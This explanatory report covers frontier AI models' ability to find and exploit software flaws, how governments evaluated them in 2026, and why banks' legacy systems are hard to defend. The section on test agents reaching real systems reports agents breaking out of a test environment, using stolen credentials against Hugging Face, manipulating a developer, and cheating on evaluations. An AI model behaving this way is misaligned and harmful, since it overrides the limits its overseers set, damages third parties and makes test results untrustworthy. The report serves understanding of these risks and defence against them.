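# Frontier AI and bank cybersecurity: old systems, supervisory reviews and access to the strongest models

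## What changed for banks in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and work out how to attack them with little human help. It said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Banks had particular reason to pay attention because they hold money and personal data and depend on a lot of old software. They also connect to one another through shared payment systems and suppliers, so a break-in at one can affect many. Within a week officials in the United States, Canada and Britain had met senior bankers to discuss the model, according to Reuters' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026).

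### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company initially limited access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now outdo nearly every human specialist at finding software flaws and building attacks on them. Over a few weeks, its staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally good models before long, and doubted that everyone who obtained one would be careful. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its Mythos models for defensive work, so that they could repair the most important software before such abilities spread. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. A wider release would have to wait for safeguards that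 could recognise and block dangerous output, and Anthropic planned to test them on a weaker model first.

Six weeks after the announcement, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join the pieces into a complete operation. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, almost never managed this on its own. Finding flaws was probably a lesser worry, since earlier models could already do that fairly well. A shortage of expertise had been one of the things holding attackers back, and that shortage now seemed to be easing. In the technical post released with the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic engineers with no security training set Mythos Preview a task in the evening and found a finished attack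 program the next morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unsupervised. If they are right, any developer that builds a good enough programming model should expect it to be capable of hacking too, even if the developer didn't intend that. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) offered some support for this on the first day, citing a source who said that OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies.

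*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, mentions accusations that Anthropic was playing up fear to draw attention to its products. It cites a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count doesn't show whether the warnings were right. The more awkward problem was that Anthropic could show very little of its evidence. More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, and publishing them would have revealed them to attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the secret reports, so that outsiders could later check that the reports had existed in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash proves nothing about a document's contents until the document is published. Better evidence came from the British government's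 AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the institute got a higher pass rate on expert-level hacking tasks from Mythos Preview than from any model before it.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a software company sells banks a program for batch payments. A business customer, such as a payroll office, uploads a file with several hundred transfers. The program checks that the customer may draw on the account named in the file, then sends the transfers on. In 2011 a programmer added a feature that lets one file draw on several accounts, but nobody extended the check to cover them. The program still checks only the first account in each file and sends transfers from the others without checking whether the customer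 may draw on them.

That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Nothing bad has happened yet. Honest customers list only their own accounts, so the program has appeared to work correctly for fifteen years, and the bank's routine tests, which mostly confirm that proper files go through, have never touched the problem. As long as the software company doesn't know about it, the vulnerability is also a zero-day. (People use the same word for a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The maker has had zero days to repair it.)

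An exploit is the working code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into unauthorised access or damage. Besides knowing that the check is incomplete, an attacker here would need a customer's login, a file that the program accepts, and a way to get the money out before the bank's fraud controls react. The ability to chain steps together therefore matters a great deal, and a flaw that looks serious is sometimes of little use to an attacker.

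Now suppose a security engineer at one of the banks finds the gap first, while testing the program with an AI model. She demonstrates it harmlessly on a test copy with made-up accounts and reports it privately to the software company. The company reproduces the fault and writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. This patch is a few lines that check every account in the file. The company sends it to all its customers. Each bank tests the patch on its own systems and installs it when payments can pause, and the danger remains until every bank has done so.

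In the weeks before a bank installs a published patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview write exploits from only a flaw's public catalogue number and the record of the code change that fixed it, which they say used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Security specialists use "time to exploit" to mean the interval between a vulnerability's public disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack. If that interval is shorter than the time a bank needs to install the patch, publishing the patch temporarily makes that bank less safe.

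Anthropic handles its real findings in much the same way. A fresh copy of the model checks whether each reported flaw is genuine and important. Human specialists then confirm the most serious cases before anyone contacts the software's maintainers, partly to avoid overwhelming them with reports. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details within 135 days of reporting a flaw to the maintainers. In early April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

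### The same skill on both sides

The engineer in the example and a thief would do nearly identical work. Both read the code, suspect a flaw, run the program to check, and build something that proves the flaw is real. The engineer needs the proof because a software company may not act on a vague warning, and because she'll want to confirm afterwards that the patch works, while the thief needs it to steal. Only their use of the result differs, which makes it hard to train a model to be good at one job and useless at the other. Carlini and colleagues observed that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

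Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. The attacker may therefore still have the advantage even if the cost of finding a way in falls by the same proportion for everyone.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic are more hopeful about the long run because of what happened with fuzzers, tools that feed a program masses of random input and watch for crashes. When programmers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did find flaws faster, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect the same of AI models once developers use them to catch mistakes before software ships, though they allow that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. The comparison seems sound for new software,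 but it is less comforting for a bank whose most important programs shipped decades ago. Also, when a fuzzer finds a crash, a person still has to build the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can build it too.

Crisanto and colleagues note that attackers with an exploit still have to choose a target, keep their access and avoid detection. They also note that weak login controls and unpatched known flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. In their view, frontier AI mainly reduces the time and effort that existing methods of attack require.

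### A bank's systems and the authorities that watch them

A customer of a large bank sees an app or a website. Programs behind it check who the customer is, screen for fraud and pass instructions along. The software behind those programs, called the core banking system, keeps the bank's accounts and posts its transactions. The bank may have bought or written its core system decades ago and added to it ever since. Old technology that a bank still depends on and finds hard to change or replace is called a legacy system. The bank also connects to card networks, national payment systems and Swift, the messaging network that banks use for cross-border payments. Much of this depends on third-party providers, the outside firms that supply cloud computing, software and data. The batch-payment program in the example would sit between the business customer and the core system, and the bank might never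 have seen its source code. Many other banks would run it too. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work for an American bank regulator, told Reuters that many banks use "the same vendors and the same solutions".

Supervisors examine individual banks and can require them to correct weaknesses. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does this for national banks, and in the euro area the European Central Bank does it for the largest banks. Central banks also monitor the whole financial system, assessing whether payments would continue and whether trouble at one bank or supplier would spread. The same institution often does both jobs, as the European Central Bank and the Bank of England do. The system-wide view is needed because a bank that looks for flaws in shared software pays for the search itself, while every other user benefits from what it finds. Aldasoro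 and colleagues think firms may therefore do too little to find and disclose flaws.

International bodies have much less power to give orders than national authorities do. Supervisors agree common standards in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its members' financial systems and advises them. These bodies can write principles and share information, but a principle normally binds a bank only after a national or European authority has put it into its own rules. The IMF has more leverage over countries that borrow from it, but that leverage is not much help in dealing with a software flaw.

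Their cyber work shares the aim of operational resilience, which is a bank's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them, during a disruption. This approach assumes that some attack or failure will get through. The Basel Committee's principles, as Crisanto and colleagues summarise them, call on banks to identify their critical operations and map everything on which those operations depend. If the bank in the example learns of the flaw on a Thursday, with no patch ready and salaries due on Friday, switching off batch payments would be the safe course. A resilient bank already knows which employers rely on the service, has another way of paying their staff, and has decided how long an outage it can tolerate. Without that preparation, the bank must choose between running a program it knows to be unsafe and leaving people unpaid.

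### Model releases from April to November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying customers sixteen days after Mythos Preview was released. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "High", below "Critical" on its own scale, and applied stricter filters for most users and looser ones for verified defenders (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). It later released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for security work (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

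In June Anthropic began to offer one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable is open to everyone, but separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos is available to approved organisations and doesn't have those cybersecurity safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describe the same split.

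| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations in Project Glasswing |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Paying customers, with safeguards |
| 7 May | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Fable: everyone, with safeguards. Mythos: Glasswing participants |
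| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after a US government order | See below |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners |
| 1 July | The US government lifts its order | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resumes |
| September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: everyone, with safeguards. Mythos: approved organisations |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: everyone, with safeguards. Mythos: approved organisations |

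Accounts of the June suspension differ. Crisanto and colleagues describe a cut-off for users outside the United States or without American citizenship, whereas Anthropic announced that it was suspending access to both models and made no exception for Americans. Anthropic's notice is the more reliable source on what it did. It is also consistent with Crisanto and colleagues' report that the US Commerce Secretary later allowed about a hundred vetted American organisations, including banks, to use Mythos 5 while the order was still in force.

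Prices fell over the same months. Once their free credits ran out, Mythos Preview users paid 25 dollars per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The November models cost 8 dollars per million, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

This raises three questions for banks. The first is how exposed they are, given the age of their systems and the time they need to repair them. The second is who gets the models without the safeguards, and whether a government or a company can withdraw that access at short notice. The third is what the authorities can require, given that their powers apply much more readily to banks than to the firms that write bank software or build the models.

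## How well the models can attack networks, and at what cost

A bank's exposure depends partly on what an attacker could do with one of these models. Testers mainly assess this by setting a model short hacking exercises, asking it to turn known flaws in real software into exploits, or putting it on a simulated network to see how far it gets. By December 2026 the best models were doing very well on all three kinds of test. But the main tests still don't include a security team watching for intruders, which every large bank has.

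### Exercises with a planted flaw

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester hides a piece of text, called the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 95 of these exercises at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

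Two Bank for International Settlements (BIS) papers, one by Aldasoro and colleagues and the other by Crisanto and colleagues, give 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. These figures appear to come from AISI's later evaluation of GPT-5.5, dated 30 April, and neither paper explains why the Mythos Preview figure differs from the earlier 73%. If the 95 exercises divide evenly among the four levels, about 24 are at expert level, so that difference is about one exercise and GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is less than one.

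These exercises test one skill at a time, and the model knows from the start that there is a flaw to find. They have also become too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* ranks tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest exercises, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, using a deliberately small token budget. Six tasks are too few to support an exact doubling time, and a test that a model always passes can't show how much better the next model is.

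### From a known flaw to a working exploit

ExploitGym is a set of 898 real vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome's JavaScript engine and ordinary programs. The tester gives the model a description of a flaw and evidence that it exists. The model must then use the flaw to run code of its own choosing, and it proves success by reading a secret text.

Some of the flaws probably don't allow an attacker to run code at all. The benchmark's creators told the research group Epoch AI that only 60–70% do, according to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The last column of the table below assumes 65%, or about 584 cases.

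| Model | Working exploits | Share of all 898 | Share of about 584 solvable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1% | 2% |

The tenfold jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview fits what Anthropic said in April about its own tests. But Mythos Preview still failed in most of the cases that were probably solvable, even with help that a real attacker would not get: someone else had already found the flaw, and the testers had switched off the standard protections that operating systems and browsers use to make flaws harder to exploit.

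A smaller test called ExploitBench leaves those protections on. It covers 41 flaws in the Chrome engine and gives a model partial credit for each stage of control it gains over the program. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5 from the US government's AI testing centre. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. So the protections no longer seem to be much of an obstacle, at least in the Chrome engine.

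### Attacks on a simulated network

An exploit gets an attacker into one machine. To steal from a company, the attacker usually has to move on to others, collect passwords and work out where the valuable data is. AISI tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and ends at a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

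Aldasoro and colleagues think attacking networks suits AI models unusually well. An attack goes through well-documented stages, and each produces error messages, logs or code that a model can read. The model finds out at once whether a step has worked and can try something else if it hasn't.

Sources differ on whether Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three or six attempts out of ten because AISI tested two versions. The version AISI had before the April announcement succeeded three times and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, which succeeded six times and also completed AISI's other range, an attack on a simulated power plant, in three attempts out of ten. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing's participants received the newer version, so six in ten is the better guide to the model that banks were asking for.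 GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three attempts out of ten.

The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. AISI had built an attack route into it, the model started with access to the network, and actions that would set off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and said it couldn't tell how the model would do against good defences.

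Later models have gone well beyond that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range modelled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices and this time did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 finished runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

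Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the result. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were off. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, though without any passwords. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring it. It was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI nonetheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a single test range may not reveal everything a model can do. It also said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, a level above GPT-5.5's rating.

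In a second set of tests, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". These tests are probably closer than the range tests to what a bank's software suppliers face, and the scores leave more room for improvement.

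AISI has also tested other companies' models on its new ranges. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the result doesn't show how Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 would perform.

### What one successful attack costs

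Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attempt at an attack of this kind uses about 100 million tokens. That would cost 5,000 to 10,000 dollars with Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much with other frontier models. Because the attacker also pays for failed attempts, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At 5,000 dollars an attempt and a 60% success rate, for example, the expected cost is about 8,300 dollars.

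The first three rows below apply that sum to the BIS estimate. The last two use AISI's median costs for a successful run on Zero Energy, which Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model and range | Cost per attempt (dollars) | Success rate | Cost per success (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 5,000–10,000 | 3 of 10 | 16,700–33,300 |
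| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 5,000–10,000 | 6 of 10 | 8,300–16,700 |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 1,000–2,000 | 3 of 10 | 3,300–6,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 429 | 11 of 11 | about 429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 168 | 12 of 12 | about 168 |

The BIS estimate looks too high. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, whereas the BIS method gives 1,000 to 2,000 dollars for a comparable Claude model. The gap probably arises because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and AI companies charge much less for text the model has already processed. The BIS paper mentions the split between input and output but not this discount. If Mythos Preview costs five times as much as an Opus model, as the paper assumes, an attempt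 would cost about 425 dollars and a success about 700.

The very cheapest figures need the opposite correction. The same run cost AISI 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them. But GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which had never finished the range, and a cheap attempt is no bargain if it always fails. (Open-weight models trail the leaders by some months, though Kimi K3.1 Pro has now drawn level with Mythos 5 on three newer ranges, according to AISI.)

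These figures can't be read as the cost of robbing a bank, because dividing by the success rate assumes that an attacker who fails can try again with the same chance of success. That's true on a range, where the testers reset the network between attempts. At a bank, a clumsy first attempt may set off an alarm, after which the security team can change passwords, cut off the affected machines and look for whatever the intruder used. A second attempt is then harder, and the attacker may not get another chance after that. The range figures also leave out the cost of getting into the network and of moving stolen money somewhere the bank can't recover it.

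The figures suggest that the labour of crossing a network no longer costs much. A criminal group used to need a skilled person for about 20 hours to do what The Last Ones requires. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on a harder network was 15.4 hours, and a group could run many copies against many targets at once. A bank that relied on being too much trouble to attack has lost some of that protection, even if its security team is as good as before.

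### When test agents reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test based on ExploitGym in which agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model were supposed to write exploits. The agents tried to obtain the answers instead. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the agents exploited a zero-day in an internal service for downloading software, gained higher access rights and reached the internet. They then targeted Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as a possible source of the solutions. They used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's live systems.

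Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached a limited amount of internal data and some credentials, but had altered nothing on its public site. The company had itself used AI to detect the intrusion and to review more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

The Hugging Face incident is some of the best evidence that skills from the tests carry over to real systems, because nobody had built the company's network for the agents to attack or planted a route through it. But OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do, and had given them a lot of computing power and freedom to act. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would have had none of those advantages, so the incident is a better guide to what someone could do with a stolen model, or with an equally capable one that has no safeguards.

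AISI had a similar problem in the same month. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators looked at 122 runs by seven models on two ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In one case, Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

Such behaviour also makes scores harder to interpret. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that passes by finding the answer somewhere has shown less of the skill that the tester meant to measure. This is only mildly reassuring for a bank, because breaking into another company to steal the answers also takes hacking skill.

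### Is the danger exaggerated?

Anthropic sells AI models, and its warnings made Mythos Preview famous, which is reason enough to want outside evidence. Some of the early outside evidence was unflattering. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited AISI's finding that GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was comparable to Mythos Preview. It added that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from the user. No wave of disasters had followed GPT-5.5's release, so it was fair to ask why access to Mythos Preview needed to be restricted.

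In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that the two models had looked equal in earlier comparisons because some testers had used the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models were already close to the maximum score on several benchmarks.

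Epoch AI largely agreed with the sceptics about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Companies with access to the model reported far more vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already examined it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time, because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

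The sceptics' other main argument is that most attackers don't need a frontier model. Crisanto and colleagues cite data from Verizon, the American telecoms company, in which 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 13% with misused login details. Ordinary security would have stopped many of these. The same paper describes an attacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of two commercial AI tools, both older than Mythos Preview. Patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the gaps the attacker used.

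That advice seems right, but it's a weak argument against worrying about the models. On ExploitGym, models wrote exploits for known flaws, so more people can now exploit each unpatched flaw. In the Mexican case, AI tools also let one person do work that would normally take a team.

Results outside the laboratory have so far been better than many people feared. Mosk compared large technology companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese ones that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and attackers did not exploit more of them than before. But the comparison covers flaws that the software's makers found first, and those makers are among the best-resourced companies in the world. It also can't show whether their customers installed the patches.

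The commercial motive is real, but it can't explain the results that AISI, a British government institute, got from a rival company's models. In April, the best result on AISI's ranges was three successes in ten on a weakly defended network with a planted route. By December, it was success in every completed run on a hardened network with no planted route. These results show that the models can carry out long attacks on their own, but not whether they can do so while a competent security team is trying to stop them. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy had no security staff on duty.

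## Why old banking systems are hard to defend

Few large banks know their own networks as well as AISI's engineers knew the ones they built for their tests, where they knew every machine. A bank's technology has often grown over fifty or sixty years, with newer programs depending on older ones, and many of its weak points are in the connections between them.

### How a bank comes to run software of several generations

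Banks bought computers early because keeping accounts is repetitive arithmetic. Many chose mainframes, large central computers that process huge numbers of transactions with very few interruptions. IBM introduced its System/360 mainframe in 1964 and has kept later models compatible with it, so a program from the 1970s can still run on a machine bought last year. Many of these programs are written in COBOL, a language designed around 1960 for business records. Its exact decimal arithmetic suits financial calculations. A bank has little reason to change a program that has posted the right balances every night for forty years.

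Banks later added cash machines, websites and phone apps. For each new service, it was usually cheapest to leave the core banking system alone and write another program to translate between the two. A core written for branches that closed in the afternoon may still post transactions in one overnight batch, while a newer program keeps a provisional balance so that the customer's app looks up to date.

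Mergers make old banking systems harder to defend. A bank that buys another gets a second core system, with its own account numbers, products and suppliers. Moving the customers across can take years, so the buyer may keep both systems and connect them. Replacing a core system is also expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core system between 2008 and 2013 for more than a billion Australian dollars, having originally budgeted 580 million.

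Age alone doesn't make a system weak. A mainframe with current hardware, a supported operating system and staff who understand it may well be safer than a ten-year-old server that everyone has forgotten.

### How much work still depends on old systems

The most quoted figures for COBOL use are unreliable. A 2017 Reuters graphic reported that 43% of banking systems used COBOL and that 220 billion lines of it were in use. In 2022 Micro Focus, which sold COBOL tools, estimated about 800 billion lines from a survey of roughly 1,100 people. Programmers certainly didn't write 580 billion lines in five years, so at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Both line counts also include other industries. And a line count is a poor measure of importance, because a thousand lines that authorise payments matter more than a million that print old reports.

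Supervisors can demand better data. In 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published a review of nearly a million technology changes that 23 firms had made in 2019. Firms with less legacy technology completed more of their changes successfully. This suggests that old systems are harder to change safely, though firms with newer technology may also be better run. The review doesn't give the share of critical services that rely on old systems, but a bank that has mapped its critical operations, as the Basel Committee asks in its principles, should be able to work out its own share.

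### One transfer through old and new layers

If a customer of a hypothetical but fairly typical bank uses her phone to pay a plumber £400 on a Sunday evening, the payment might pass through six layers.

| Layer | Decade | Its part in the payment | A flaw that could sit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app and its server | 2020s | Logs the customer in and takes her request | Fails to check that she owns the account |
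| Payment service | 2000s | Checks limits and looks for fraud | Uses an outdated software library |
| Message queue | 1990s | Holds requests until the core is ready | Accepts messages from any internal program |
| Translator | 1990s | Turns each request into a fixed-length record | Cuts off or misplaces data that doesn't fit |
| Core banking system | 1980s | Takes 400 pounds from her account | Never checks who sent the instruction |
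| Payment gateway | 2010s | Signs the payment and sends it to the plumber's bank | Relies on an old cryptographic method |

The missing check in the core was reasonable in the 1980s, because only a branch terminal could send the core an instruction and a clerk had already looked at the customer's signature. The queue now links the core to hundreds of other programs. An intruder who controlled one of them, perhaps a forgotten reporting tool, might be able to put a payment into the queue. The core would then post it even though no customer had logged in and no fraud checks had run.

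Each team at the bank could test its own layer and find nothing seriously wrong. A scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities would probably catch the outdated library but not the gap between the queue and the core, because no public catalogue lists a flaw that exists at only one bank.

### The separate weaknesses

Banks often have incomplete lists of their machines and programs, which is how a reporting tool can be forgotten. Their lists of the outside code inside those programs are even less complete. In a joint statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said firms should be able to identify and monitor the external applications, libraries and services in their networks. Without a list of these, a bank that hears about a new flaw has to spend the first days finding out whether it is affected.

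Suppliers eventually stop issuing patches for old products, and any flaw found after that stays unfixed, even if the bank knows it uses the product. The British authorities asked boards to consider the greater exposure from "end-of-life systems or those out of vendor support" when deciding what to spend, according to Financial Reporter's *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*.

A bank's own programs become harder to understand when the people who wrote them retire. The documentation may describe a program as it was in 1995, leaving the code as the only full account of what the program does now. A new programmer can learn COBOL in a few months, but it takes much longer to learn why a particular program treats accounts opened before 1987 differently, and whether anything still depends on that.

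Changing a program in an old banking system often breaks something else. A program may write a file every night that three other departments read, and the programmer who changes it may not know about any of them. Fixing a security flaw can therefore stop salary payments or produce wrong tax statements. Banks respond by testing for longer, which is sensible but delays every patch.

Some banks also have flat networks, in which most machines can contact most others, so an intruder can go almost anywhere. Banks usually connected machines this way because it was convenient. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they broke into. A security team that takes an hour to react would be too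 late to stop an attacker moving at that speed from reaching other machines.

Smaller banks mostly rent their core systems. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that three companies, Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS, supplied core systems to more than 70% of American banks. These companies have more security staff than a small bank could hire. But the bank usually can't inspect or repair the code, and a flaw in one product could affect many banks at once.

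### Does AI make old code more dangerous?

In April, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, told Reuters that Mythos Preview could examine a bank's whole architecture and reach unnoticed flaws in the old parts. Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security company TLPBLACK, also told Reuters that month that such a model "would have a field day finding exploits" in certain IBM systems. Both know the field, but they also sell security services, and neither offered test results on a bank's systems.

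Adrian and colleagues write that advanced models can find and exploit flaws in old or specialised code, including code in languages that few human attackers know. Later, discussing poorer countries, they list AI's "more limited effectiveness" against bespoke systems as a mitigating factor. They don't give direct evidence for either statement. Both can be true, since a model may analyse COBOL well but fail to interpret one bank's private conventions, but they have different implications for what a bank should fix first.

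The best evidence that AI makes old code riskier comes from software outside banking. Adrian and colleagues mention two flaws that Mythos Preview found, a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The FFmpeg flaw had survived more than a million automated test runs, so long use and repeated testing don't show that a program is safe. But both programs have public source code and are written mainly in C, a language that millions of people know, so these finds aren't evidence of how well AI can find flaws in COBOL.

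There is decent evidence that models can at least read COBOL and similar languages, because banks already use them for that in the modernisation projects described below. But an attacker would need a copy of the bank's code, which, unlike OpenBSD's public source code, normally sits on the bank's own machines. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, but the attacker would still have to steal that program first.

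The public tests also measure a different skill. ExploitGym and ExploitBench consist largely of memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory. These errors are common in C and much rarer in COBOL, where programmers generally fix the size of each field in advance. A flaw in a COBOL core is more likely to be a missing check or a wrong rule, like the one in the transfer example. A model can recognise such a flaw only with information about what the bank meant the program to do, which may not be in the code.

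The claim is therefore best supported for the software around the core, such as queues, web servers, operating systems and commercial IBM products, because attackers can get copies and practise on them. For a bank's private COBOL, the argument is plausible but has not been tested publicly. Relying on hardly anyone understanding such code was never a good defence, and models have made it weaker. Models also give the bank an advantage, because it has the source code and can use them to search it for flaws before an attacker gets a copy.

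### Protecting a system without replacing it

A bank that can't repair a flaw can still limit the damage or make the flaw harder to reach. Security specialists call these measures "compensating controls". In its May survey of how banks were reacting, S&P Global (2026) quoted the Dutch bank ING as saying it was working with suppliers that had access to Mythos Preview "to implement immediate compensating controls". ING had no access of its own, so this was one of the few things it could do quickly.

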